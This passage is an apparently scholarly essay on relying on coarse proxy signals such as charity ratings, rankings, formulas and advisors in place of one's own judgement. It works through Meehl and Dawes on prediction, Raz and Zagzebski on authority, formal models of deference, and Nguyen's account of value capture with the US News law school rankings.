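# Relying on coarse proxy signals in place of one's own judgement of what is good

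## What a coarse signal is and what it can displace

People often decide whether something is good by looking at a stand-in for its goodness, such as an exam mark, a place in a ranking, a seal of approval, or an advisor's yes or no. This saves a lot of time and often leads to better choices than people would make unaided. But philosophers, economists and psychologists have worried about it, for reasons that differ more than they first appear to. The stand-in may be inaccurate, or may become less accurate when people pursue it. People may also come to care about it instead of what it stands for, or lose the ability to judge for themselves.

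### Proxies and coarse signals

A proxy stands in for what one cares about and is easier to observe or measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists some everyday examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. Each measure is related to the value it stands in for but falls well short of capturing all of it.

Suppose a donor wants her money to do a lot of good for people who badly need help. She has little time to study charities, so she gives to any charity that a certain rating site marks with a tick. The site's staff read each charity's accounts, work out what share of its spending goes on programmes rather than offices and fundraising, turn that share into a score out of 100, and award a tick for 70 or more. They publish the tick but not the score.

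The tick is a proxy, since a charity can spend 95% of its money on programmes that help nobody. Neth distinguishes several ways to build a proxy, any of which the site could have used. The donor's full value can be written as a function *u* of *n* features of a charity, such as how many people it reaches, how badly off they are and how carefully it spends. A subset proxy depends on only *k* of those features (*k* < *n*), usually the measurable ones. The staff might instead measure everything she cares about but combine it too simply, for example by adding x and y when her value is a weighted sum αx + βy whose weights nobody knows. A proxy might also share no features with the value. The donor may not care about spending ratios in themselves but believe that thrifty charities tend to be effective. The tick is then a correlated proxy, and her reliance on it is only as sound as that belief.

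Coarseness is a separate property. A coarse signal has few possible values, so many different situations produce the same one. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper on certifiers of quality, give the example of a certifier who reports "Pass" or "Certified" when the measurement was 73 out of 100. On the donor's site, charities scoring 71 and 98 get the same tick, while charities scoring 69 and 71, which hardly differ, fall on opposite sides of the line. Publishing the scores would fix this, but they would still measure spending ratios rather than good done. A coarse signal can also be well founded. A friend who knows the field and has visited the charity may answer with only a "yes", but base it on nearly everything that matters. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that coarse reporting can even inform the public better overall, because candidates of middling quality,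 whom an exact grade would put off, come forward for certification.

### Metrics, advisors and deference

Here, a metric is a score someone pursues, and an advisor is a source someone consults. The same signal can be either. The tick is a metric for a charity's director, who needs it to keep donations coming in, and an advisor for a donor, though the donor could make it a metric too by taking pride in giving only to charities with a tick for a year. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) takes an example from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the *US News* rankings of American law schools. Administrators pursued a higher ranking because donations and applications fell when their school slipped, and their own values may not have changed. But many prospective students took their idea of the "best" school from the list.

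The distinction matters because the two uses go wrong in different ways. People who pursue a score put pressure on it. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that this pressure lies behind Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. One donor glancing at a tick puts no such pressure on it, but when a hundred thousand donors do the same, the directors who want their money start to pursue the tick.

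A person's own evaluation differs from both because she judges, with or without help, how good something is from its features and her own reasons. Wentworth (2023), in *Bids to Defer on Value Judgements*, compares two remarks about broccoli. Told that it lowers cholesterol, he starts to wonder where the claim came from and how much he cares about cholesterol. Told that it is "good for you", he feels invited to skip those questions and just remember the conclusion. A commenter fairly replied that this depends on the hearer, since someone who knows a bit about nutrition will guess at fibre or micronutrients and so recover some of the reasons. Similarly, "This charity delivers a net for five dollars" gives the donor information she can use to evaluate the charity, whereas a tick gives her a finished evaluation. How much of the reasoning she can reconstruct from the tick depends on what she knows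 about the site.

When the donor accepts the finished evaluation, she defers. Deference is holding a belief or choosing an act because another source endorses it, without relying on that source's reasons. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defines deference in belief by what sustains the belief. A person who asks for advice, sees the point of it, and from then on believes for that reason is no longer deferring, even though the advice prompted the belief. Howell also separates deferring in action from deferring in belief. Unsure of his sense of style, he might wear whichever shirt his wife picks and form no view on whether it looks best. The donor can likewise send the money and keep an open mind about the charity.

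People can't always tell which of these they are doing. The forum essay *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests that someone may be deferring if they can't easily call to mind the arguments for a judgement, what would change their mind about it, or what the alternative would look like, though it admits that these signs aren't proof. A donor who can give no reason for supporting a charity except that it has the tick is probably deferring.

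### Three things the tick can displace

Displacement means that a signal replaces a person's own evaluation. The signal can replace a single verdict, the person's standard of what counts as good, or their ability to judge.

In December the donor wants to make a single gift of $200 for malaria nets, sees a tick beside one of the net charities on the site, and gives to it. Without the site, she would have spent an evening reading the charity's reports and formed her own view of it. The tick has replaced that view, but not her idea of a good charity, which is still one that does a lot for people who need it. If a newspaper found the charity's nets rotting in a warehouse, she would conclude that the site was wrong.

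Some years later she does read such a report and dismisses it, because she now thinks the tick is what makes the charity good. She also thinks the hospice at the end of her road isn't a good charity, whatever it does for the dying, because it has no tick. The tick has displaced her own standard, as shown by the fact that she no longer considers whether the site might be mistaken. She may not have noticed the change. Nguyen describes academics who would still say they care about truth and understanding, but who judge each of their articles by its citations and the rank of the journal. Similarly, the donor may still talk about helping people while judging every charity by its tick.

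Then a neighbour asks her about a new food bank, too small for the site to have rated. She would like to form a view but no longer can, because she doesn't know what to ask the organisers, what a food bank ought to cost to run, or which answers should worry her.

One of these losses doesn't have to lead to the next, and the later ones can happen separately. A retired auditor might take the tick as her whole idea of a good charity and still be able, if somebody made her, to go through a food bank's books and find everything wrong with them. Another donor might firmly believe that charity is for helping people but have no idea how to tell whether a given charity does. "Loss" may be slightly the wrong word for someone who started giving at eighteen with the site already on her phone, because she never developed the standard or the skill. Nguyen similarly allows that a metric may replace a value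 someone already has, or may offer a ready-made value to someone still working out her own.

Confusing these muddles the argument, because handing over a verdict is often sensible. The site's staff spend weeks on what the donor would do in an evening. *Tools for deferring gracefully* points out that there are too many important questions for anyone to think them all through. People also often defer without noticing. Wentworth notes that he relies every day on product safety standards he has never studied. Even Howell, who thinks there is something wrong with moral deference, allows that someone who could learn a moral fact by herself only with substantial difficulty may be right to defer almost every time. His complaint is that deferring can be the right thing to do and still be sub-optimal, because it would have been better to gain the knowledge without deferring.

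Losing the standard or the ability matters even if every gift happens to go to the right place. A donor for whom "good" just means "ticked" can't object when the site changes its formula for the worse, and one who can't assess a charity can't check the site's ratings or judge a charity it hasn't rated. She might knowingly accept these losses to save time. Nguyen treats this as a trade-off and doesn't claim that it is always a bad one. But someone has to weigh both sides, and a donor who has lost the standard is badly placed to do so.

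The two cases also need different evidence. A researcher can test whether a donor does well to follow the tick on a gift by checking whether charities with ticks do more good than the ones she would have chosen herself. That comparison doesn't show whether the tick has displaced her standard of what is good. A donor who makes controlled use of the tick selects, monitors and revises it in the light of her fuller values, but in an ordinary year she gives to exactly the same charities as a donor who has forgotten that there are any fuller values. The two behave differently only when the tick visibly fails to match the good done, so a researcher has to find or construct such cases. Nguyen reports that many people have told him they put on a Fitbit for the sake of health or happiness and years later found they had forgotten that larger goal. Their accounts make it believable that the first kind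 of donor can turn into the second, but they don't show how often this happens.

To test her ability to judge, one has to take the tick away, see how well she judges without it, and compare that with how she judged before or with how people who never had the site judge. A single act of deference could hardly show up in such a test. In a doctoral thesis on moral deference, Covaci (2019) accordingly argues against repeated deference rather than single acts of it.

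### Kant's book, pastor and doctor

Kant raised this worry in 1784, long before rating sites, in *An Answer to the Question*, the essay usually known as "What Is Enlightenment?". He calls the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else "minority", and says it is self-incurred when the person has the intelligence but lacks the courage. He thinks minority is comfortable, because someone with "a book that understands for me", a spiritual advisor to supply their conscience and a doctor to decide their diet need not trouble themselves, as long as they can pay.

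These are all advisors in the sense above. Kant's comfortable person begins by handing over verdicts to them, and Kant fears that he will lose the ability to judge for himself. In Kant's picture, guardians keep people in a walking cart, as one does with infants, and warn them of the dangers of walking alone. In time the person grows fond of his minority and is "really unable for the time being" to use his own understanding, because nobody ever let him try. "For the time being" matters, because Kant thinks a few falls would teach such people to walk. But he supports his argument only with this picture, which fits a skill that never developed better than one that faded. He hardly discusses the displacement of a person's standard, except perhaps when he calls precepts and formulas the ball and chain of a lasting minority.

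Kant also permits more deference than his famous lines suggest. An officer on duty must obey his orders without arguing, and a citizen must pay his taxes, but each may publish, as a scholar, his reasons for thinking the order or the tax mistaken. In Howell's terms, they must defer in action but are free to believe otherwise. So Kant can't object to the donor who follows the tick in December and keeps her own opinion of the site.

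### Three views and where they part

One current view is that a person with access to a signal more reliable than her own judgement should let that signal decide. In Linda Zagzebski's version, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Epistemic Authority*, an authority's belief replaces one's other reasons on the matter rather than adding to them. Nguyen holds that metrics replace the richer values they simplify, which he calls value capture, and that this harms even people who agreed to it. Howell holds that a correct verdict is not enough, because a person who reaches it by deferring may still lack something that a good judge of such matters would have.

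Much of the disagreement is about what the donor's judgement is for. A sufficiently accurate tick makes her judgement redundant if its only purpose is to send the money where it does most good, but if her seeing why the charity is good matters in itself, no gain in accuracy will make up for losing that. People also disagree about how much a yes-or-no signal leaves out, and whether the missing information would have changed the gift. The case for following the better signal assumes that the tick stays accurate once charities start working to earn it, which Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt.

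Other differences are factual, and a philosopher's examples can't settle much about them: whether people who work with a measure really come to treat it as the aim, and whether judgement weakens without use or recovers after a few mistakes, as Kant supposed. Zagzebski, Nguyen and Howell would all have reason to care about a more practical question, which is whether the donor can arrange her giving so that she benefits from the tick but could still tell when it was wrong.

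## The case for letting a better signal decide

The best evidence for letting the more reliable signal decide comes from contests in which people wrote down their predictions and later checked them against the outcome. Psychologists and sociologists have run such contests since the 1920s, mostly between trained professionals and simple formulas, and the professionals have rarely won.

### Experts against formulas

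Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at Minnesota, collected the early comparisons of two prediction methods in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In the clinical method, a person looks over the evidence and forms an impression. In the statistical method, a clerk puts some of the same evidence into an equation or a table. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the book's conclusion. Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one counts, and in all but one the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better.

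One of these studies covered 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first grades from their school rank and an aptitude score. The university's counsellors had the same information, plus several more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Among the 73 men, the counsellors' predictions correlated .35 with the grades and the clerk's .45, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Among the women, the figures were .69 and .70. In his book, Meehl treats both differences as insignificant, but Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the gap for men significant. With so few men, the book's reading is probably safer. On either reading, the extra information gave the counsellors no advantage.

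Meehl was fairly cautious. He complained that most studies gave little information about how skilled the clinicians were, and that nearly all of them predicted success in training, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. In 2000 Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled a much larger set of studies on health and behaviour, and found the mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average. According to Grove and Meehl, the comparison covered 136 studies, and in each the human judge had at least as much information as the formula, and usually more. They counted one side as more accurate only if the gap was fairly large, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the humans were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were close to a tie. The eight studies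 that favoured the humans had nothing obvious in common.

Grove and Meehl count the ties in the formula's favour, because a formula is usually cheaper than a case conference. That makes sense for a hospital, but less clearly for someone who also wants to keep using her own judgement, since a tie means she could have judged for herself without losing accuracy.

A more recent review of medical forecasts found an even smaller difference. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* covers 41 studies that compared doctors' predictions of how patients would fare with those of prediction models. The models ranked a patient who went on to have the outcome above one who didn't a median of 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the doctors, and 58 of 124 direct comparisons showed no significant difference. But the reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies as at high risk of bias,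 so this is weak evidence that doctors now predict as well as the models. Across the whole literature, a decent formula probably seldom does much worse than an expert and often does better.

### Why crude formulas do so well

The formula doesn't even have to be a good one. Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* compared experts with what he called improper linear models. A proper linear model multiplies each of several facts about a case by the weight that best fits past outcomes, then adds up the results. An improper model does the same with weights chosen in some other way, which can include making them all equal.

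At the University of Oregon, Dawes took each psychology graduate student's test score, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of their college, put the three on a common scale, and added them. The sum correlated .48 with the ratings that faculty gave the students some years later. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated only .19, although that figure rests on 23 students. In another study, 80 graduate students at Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten facts about each, and their predictions had an average correlation of .33 with the actual grades. Adding the ten facts with equal weights gave a correlation of .60. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also drew the weights at random, ten thousand times for each set of data, fixing only whether a fact counted for or against the student. Predictions made with these random weights had an average correlation of .51.

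Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors noted various features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had noted did predict survival once a statistician combined them in an equation. Kuncel (2013) reports that several reviews also found that people collect information effectively but combine it less well.

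Exact weights matter little because different weightings mostly agree. If X and Y are unrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate .80. Inconsistency does hurt predictions. When researchers fitted a linear model to a judge's past judgements, with no information about the outcomes, the model usually predicted those outcomes better than the judge had. For the Illinois students, the correlation between predictions and outcomes rose from .33 to .50. The gain came from looking at the right facts, counting them in the right direction, and doing the same thing every time. It can't have come from subtle wisdom in the judges' weightings, because random weights did about as well.

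So a better signal needn't come from a stranger. The donor from the previous section could list the four or five things that matter to her in a charity, score each charity on them, and give to whichever had the highest total. She would still be using her own standard, and would give up only the task of combining the scores in her head, which people seem to do badly. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further, and think experts should sometimes decide all their high-stakes cases by a formula simple enough for a clever eight-year-old to work out.

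### Authority that replaces one's own reasons

Joseph Raz reached a similar position in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) by asking when anyone ought to obey. According to his normal justification thesis, someone normally has legitimate authority over a person if that person would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The donor has reason to help people in need, so a friend who knows the field passes this test if the donor would help them more by doing as the friend says. The friend's rank or confidence does not matter in itself.

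Raz added that a legitimate directive replaces some of the person's own reasons. In his example, two people in a dispute each present their case to an arbitrator, who decides based on what they told her. If one of them then weighed her decision alongside his original arguments, he would count those arguments twice, and there would have been no point in going to arbitration. He can still think she was wrong, as long as he doesn't act on that opinion.

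Zagzebski carries both ideas over to belief. For her, another person is an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. Letting their belief replace my own reasons goes further than the usual advice to give experts a lot of weight. It seems wasteful at first, because even a poor judge knows something.

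### An advisor who is right four times in five

Much of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose the donor regularly chooses between two charities, one better than the other, with no prior reason to favour either. On her own, she picks the better one 60% of the time. A friend who says only yes or no to her pick is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

The friend is right and the donor wrong in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of choices, and the donor is right and the friend wrong in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. So they disagree 44% of the time, and the friend is right in 32/44, or about 73%, of those cases. A donor who wants to choose well should follow the friend every time. Even if she weighed the two opinions perfectly, she would make the same choices as if she had ignored her own.

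Her view still has some value, because it affects how sure she should be. When the two agree, the choice is right about 86% of the time, against 73% when they differ. She could use that difference to decide when to ask a second friend. But these figures assume that their mistakes are independent, which is generous to her view. If both had read the same misleading brochure, they would make more of the same mistakes. If their overall accuracy stayed the same, her view would be right in an even smaller share of their disagreements.

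The donor may do better than always following the friend if her 60% is an average over easy and hard cases. Say she used to be a nurse, and a fifth of the choices are between clinics, where she is right 90% of the time. On everything else she is right 52.5% of the time, so her average is still 60%. When she and the friend disagree about clinics, she is right about 69% of the time. If she follows her own view on clinics and the friend's on the rest, her accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 80% = 82%, compared with 80% for always following the friend.

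The improvement is small, at 20 more good choices in a thousand, and easy to lose. On ordinary choices, her own judgement is 27.5 percentage points less accurate than the signal, so mistaking about 73 of the 800 ordinary choices for ones in her special field would erase the gain. She has to be able to recognise the fifth of choices that are in her field, and feeling sure that a choice is one of them may not be enough.

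Meehl gave a well-known example of a justified exception. An equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher has just learnt that the professor broke his leg and is in a hip cast. The researcher should obviously ignore the equation. Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians think they have found exceptions like this far too often. Clinicians and the formula do equally well where they agree, so if clinicians were usually right where they disagreed, they would do better overall, and the studies show that they don't. A cast is also an unambiguous fact with an obvious consequence, which is seldom true of the evidence that persuades a parole board that someone is an exception.

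However, Grove and Meehl admit a gap in this argument. Many disagreements come from ordinary inconsistency rather than deliberate exceptions, and a few good exceptions could be hidden among many slips. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two. So the evidence doesn't show that the nurse's strategy fails, though it does suggest that people who think they are in her position are often wrong.

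Experiments in which the judge sees the formula's answer first are also discouraging. In a study of 543 students that Meehl reviewed, counsellors who knew the equation's prediction tended to do worse than the equation alone, although the result was only borderline significant. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments in which AI systems gave the advice. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of them was better alone. MIT Sloan's summary notes that combinations did better on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI, which fits the example of the nurse and her clinics. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023 and are a weak guide to present systems. In medicine, however, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*,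 still find that clinicians working with a language model don't consistently beat the model alone, though they call the evidence highly uncertain.

### What to do about a bad authority

Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that replacing one's own reasons with an expert's verdict leaves one defenceless when the verdict is bad. Suppose the friend has a breakdown, or takes a bribe, and tells the donor to support an orphanage that beats its children. The friend's verdict was supposed to replace the donor's own reasons, including her reasons against beating children. If she has set those aside, she has no grounds left to object. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisors, whose opinions are evidence to weigh along with everything else. Christoph Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, also objects that someone who already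 had good reasons for what the authority believes would have to stop relying on them, which seems strange.

Defenders of replacement reply that the friend's verdict replaces only the donor's reasons about which charity is better. The donor keeps her reasons for thinking that the friend is a good judge of charities, and on Zagzebski's account the friend's authority depends on those. If the friend recommends funding the beating of children, that is very strong evidence that something has gone wrong with the friend, who loses her authority before the donor has to decide whether to obey.

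I think this reply works for outrageous cases, but only if we accept some of what Lackey wanted. To notice that the advice is outrageous, the donor must still hold views about orphanages and compare the advice with them. So she still uses her own judgement to check the source, even though it no longer decides ordinary cases. Raz distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. The total of a long column of figures may be wrong by thousands, and nobody will know without adding it all up again. But if just one of the figures has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see the mistake at a glance, though it may be tiny. Letting people reject clear mistakes takes little extra work, because they needn't redo the sum to find them. Raz didn't commit himself to such a rule, but pointed out that authority could still do its job under it. The rule doesn't protect the donor from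 a friend whose advice is wrong but plausible, and a careful fraud would make sure his advice was plausible.

### Deferring as handing over decisions

Good experts are also often unsure how good they are. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest and show that the standard principle of deference, Reflection, fails for them. Under Reflection, the donor adopts the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be. In symbols, π(· | P = ρ) = ρ, where π stands for her probabilities, P for the expert's, and ρ for one particular set the expert might have. But when the donor supposes that the expert's probabilities are ρ, she must be certain that they are, while a modest expert with those probabilities is unsure. She therefore can't match the expert on this point, so she can't follow Reflection with anyone who might be modest.

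A popular repair, New Reflection, tells a donor to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning what the expert's own opinions are. This is far too weak. Suppose that either a or b is true, and that the expert gives the true one a probability of only 20%. An expert who learnt her own opinions could work out from them which of the two was true. A donor who puts the odds at 50–50 therefore satisfies New Reflection, even though betting with this expert loses every time.

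Dorst and colleagues propose instead that a person defers to an expert when, for every decision, she would rather use the expert's opinions than her own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. It is equivalent to a condition on her probabilities that they call Total Trust, which is roughly that if she learns the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, her own estimate should be at least t as well. They prove that it is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than hers on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

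"Any decision" is a demanding condition, as the 60/80 example shows. Suppose the donor favours charity A and the friend favours B. The friend's probability for A is 20%, but taking the donor's own view into account raises it to 12/44, or about 27%. In an even choice between the two, she should still pick B. But suppose she is offered a gamble that gains three units of good if A is the better charity and loses one if it isn't, which is worth taking if A's probability is above 25%. Going by the friend's probability she would refuse, when she should accept. If the friend had favoured A too, she should also have accepted, so for this gamble she does better by following her own opinion than the friend's. She should defer to the friend on which charity to pick, but not on every decision that depends on which is better.

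Dorst and colleagues also describe local deference, which means deferring on some questions but not others. A person might trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. The donor who used to be a nurse could likewise defer on everything except clinics.

### Whether people take enough advice

People seem to follow better signals too rarely. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) asked people to estimate facts such as the year of a historical event, then showed them someone else's estimate and let them revise. If two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, the best guess is the midpoint, but people stayed closer to their own first answer. They also lost trust in an advisor more easily than they gained it. The usual explanation is that people know their own reasons but can't see the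 advisor's, and a donor who sees only a tick would be in much the same position.

Experiments differ on whether people discount machines even more. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for instance about how well business students would do. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. But in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave the same numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. This preference was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople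 did, and were less accurate as a result.

The two findings are compatible because Logg and her colleagues mostly studied people who hadn't seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst and his colleagues studied people who had. If people admire a signal until its first visible mistake and then drop it, they trust it too much at first and too little afterwards. So these experiments don't show that people always trust themselves too much. Other evidence shows the opposite error, automation bias, in which people follow a machine that is plainly wrong.

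### Questions without an answer key

Every contest described so far had an outcome to score against. In *The Actuary’s Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) argues that Meehl's result applies to problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Predicting whether a parolee will reoffend is such a problem, but judging whether a charity is good mostly isn't, unless someone first decides what counts as good.

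Counting correct diagnoses doesn't always show whether a rule or a doctor judged better. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules (2015)* found that differences between rules and doctors probably came from different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A lower threshold misses fewer sick people but labels more healthy people ill. The better method then depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

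Dawes saw the difficulty and thought crude formulas could still help. He wrote that an admissions committee would really like to predict something like "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define well, let alone measure within twenty years. He proposed adding up the things that probably go with it. To critics who expected human judgement to do better on such matters, he replied that they had not produced an example in 25 years. That is a fair answer to someone who claims judgement is superior there, but without an outcome to check, nobody can produce an example in the formula's favour either.

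Dawes's best practical example comes from Denver, where the police wanted a new bullet in 1974 and the city's argument about it mixed up ballistics with policy. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and they named stopping an armed attacker, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three points. The policymakers couldn't agree how much each should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally and found a bullet that did better on all three than the one the police were using. The city adopted it. Tests on a firing range could show that the experts' ratings were wrong, but no test could do that for the weights. Dawes notes that only eight bullets could have come first under any weighting, because for each of the others some bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and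 safety, but choosing among those eight still meant deciding how much a bystander's safety should count.

The Oregon study also depends on human judgement, though less directly. Dawes's three numbers were better than the admissions committee at predicting which students the faculty would later call outstanding, so the predictions were tested against people's own evaluations. If the faculty had habitually called students outstanding because their three numbers were high, the formula would have predicted those ratings almost perfectly, and nobody could have learnt anything from its success.

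## The case that metrics take the place of values

Nguyen worries about people who have adopted a score as their standard and so, unlike the faculty in Dawes's study, have no standard of their own to check it against.

Nguyen begins with a holiday in Europe that a relative of his had planned with two old friends, John and Shelley. The relative was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps, and they refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking. They also cancelled dinners when they hadn't met the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, and that the step count was just clearer than anything else they had to consider.

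### What counts as value capture

Nguyen sets three conditions. First, a person has values that are rich, subtle or still half formed. Second, she is then immersed in a setting, often an institution, that gives her an explicit statement of one of those values, usually simplified or turned into a number. Third, that statement, unmodified, comes to dominate her practical reasoning in that part of her life. The same can happen to a group, such as a philosophy department that starts to run its teaching by the university's student evaluation scores.

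The third condition excludes someone who takes a value from her family or religion and modifies it. It also excludes someone who makes controlled use of a score without letting it dominate. For example, an applicant who wants to work as an activist for immigration reform looks at law school rankings because a well-ranked school would give her influence, but she will accept a lower-ranked school if it teaches activist work better. Consent makes no difference to whether someone is captured, so a person who buys a Fitbit hoping that it will take over how she exercises, and gets her wish, is as captured as someone who was brainwashed.

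Capture takes two forms. In wholesale capture, people change how they describe their own values, like someone who chose a career for joy and now cares only about the money. In application capture, people describe their values as before but use the metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. The donor who came to judge every charity by its tick and the academics who count citations are both examples. Nguyen suspects that application capture is just as common as wholesale capture. It is also harder to detect, because people surveyed about their values would give the same answer as before.

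In 2026 Nguyen published a book, *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes a definition he gave around that time on the journalist Chris Hayes's podcast, in which someone with rich or developing values meets a simplified version of them, typically a number, "and the simplified version takes over". This is close to the article's definition, but it omits the requirement that the person adopt the simplified version unmodified. Without that requirement, someone who took over a score and then adjusted it a little might also count as captured. The article needs the requirement because it mainly objects to values that nobody has adjusted. The book's subtitle also suggests that it aims to offer a way out of capture, while the article aims to set out the harms.

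### Why clear scores win

People don't have to adopt the scores they are judged by as their own values. A department could report its numbers to the university and ignore them in its own discussions. Nguyen gives several reasons why this is hard.

People tend to believe what they find easy to take in, an effect psychologists study as cognitive fluency. They accept a claim more readily if they have met it before or if it is printed in a more legible font. Numbers are extremely familiar, so Nguyen expects a ranking to seem more credible than an applicant's vague sense that she would fit in at a particular school. This is plausible, but the font experiments are about believing statements, and believing that Yale is the best law school is different from wanting to attend whichever school ranks first.

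Another reason comes from Nguyen's work on games. A player knows exactly what she is trying to do and how well she is doing it, while a parent or a scholar seldom does. Games offer brief relief from that uncertainty. Someone who adopts a score as her aim at work gets the same relief, but only by simplifying what she cares about.

Scores also make it easier to justify oneself to other people. It is hard to explain why a sour cabbage casserole is so comforting on a bleak day, or why a little-read article is the best thing one has written, but everyone understands a citation count. In Nguyen's experience, a group can agree that it cares most about something like fostering curiosity and still make its daily decisions by whatever clear metric is available. Someone who argues for curiosity has to make the case again each time, while a colleague can simply cite the evaluation scores.

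This last reason is probably the strongest, since it doesn't require anyone to make a mistake or enjoy having a simple goal. But it means that a department could base its decisions on a score that every member privately thought was silly, in which case the group would be captured even though no individual member was.

### The tailoring argument

Nguyen's argument against capture has changed since an early version of the article, which argued that capture violates autonomy. He dropped that argument after reading feminist work on how much even autonomous people depend on others for their values, though he thinks a better version may be possible. The published article makes an instrumental argument instead, that people who help shape their own values end up with better ones because they know more about their own lives than any institution does.

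He starts from Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997). According to Millgram, people don't derive specific aims, such as running a faster marathon or writing rigorous papers, from an abstract idea of the good. They try an aim and live with it for a while. Their interest or boredom is evidence of whether the aim suits them, and they adjust it accordingly.

Nguyen tried two different aims in rock climbing. Climbers share a scale of difficulty, and most beginners try to work their way up it. When he did the same, his climbing days were full of exhaustion and dread. So he started looking for the most elegant climbs and tried to do them with as much delicacy and control as he could. After that he came home restored and happy. Other climbers flourish by working up the difficulty scale, so he could hardly have known which aim would suit him without trying both.

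He could make this change because people can interpret "climbing well" in many ways. But a Fitbit user can't change how the device counts steps, just as an applicant can't change the formula behind a ranking. Nguyen compares this to a phone's licence agreement, which one can only accept or refuse as a whole. If the Fitbit user accepts the metric unchanged, her boredom or enjoyment no longer affects the content of her values.

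An aim that she never adjusted might still suit her, if whoever designed it had people like her in mind. Nguyen thinks this is unlikely, because large institutions need measures that many people can apply in the same way, and whose results they can add up and compare. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995). The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, and a king who gave each soldier a hide gave them all roughly the same living. But only local people could say how much land made up a hide. A distant office could manage acres much more easily, since an acre is the same size everywhere, however fertile the land is.

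A teacher can write different advice for a future nurse and a future journalist, but an admissions officer can't sort written comments in a spreadsheet the way she can sort grades. Nguyen doesn't think better metrics would solve the problem, because the features that make a measure useful to a large institution also make it a poor fit for one person's life. Someone who adopts such a measure unchanged will probably end up with values that suit her less well than those she could have worked out herself.

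Nguyen notes that a captured person can be wholehearted and energetic, like a capitalist fully committed to making money. This is a problem for the argument because, on Millgram's account, energy and engagement are signs that a value suits someone, so the capitalist's experience gives him a reason to carry on. Nguyen could reply that the man would have been happier with something he never tried, or that the pleasure of a clear goal hides the poor fit. Either may be true, but then people's feelings are a less reliable guide to a bad fit than the argument requires.

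The argument also works best for values about hobbies, careers and education, because it concerns what makes the valuer's own life go well. If the donor finds malaria nets boring, her boredom isn't evidence of whether they keep children alive. She does need feedback on her standard of a good charity, but it has to come mostly from what happens to the recipients.

### The law school rankings

Nguyen treats capture as well documented, and his main evidence is Espeland and Sauder's book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Much of the research appears in an earlier report for the Law School Admission Council. That report, *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland 2007), dates the first *US News* law school ranking to 1987, when the magazine polled 183 deans, got 96 replies, and published a top 20. The magazine has ranked law schools every year since 1990. Nguyen writes that there were no law school rankings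 before *US News*, which isn't quite right, because *Change* magazine had listed a top nine in the 1970s. But until the 1980s, mostly academics and administrators produced and used university rankings.

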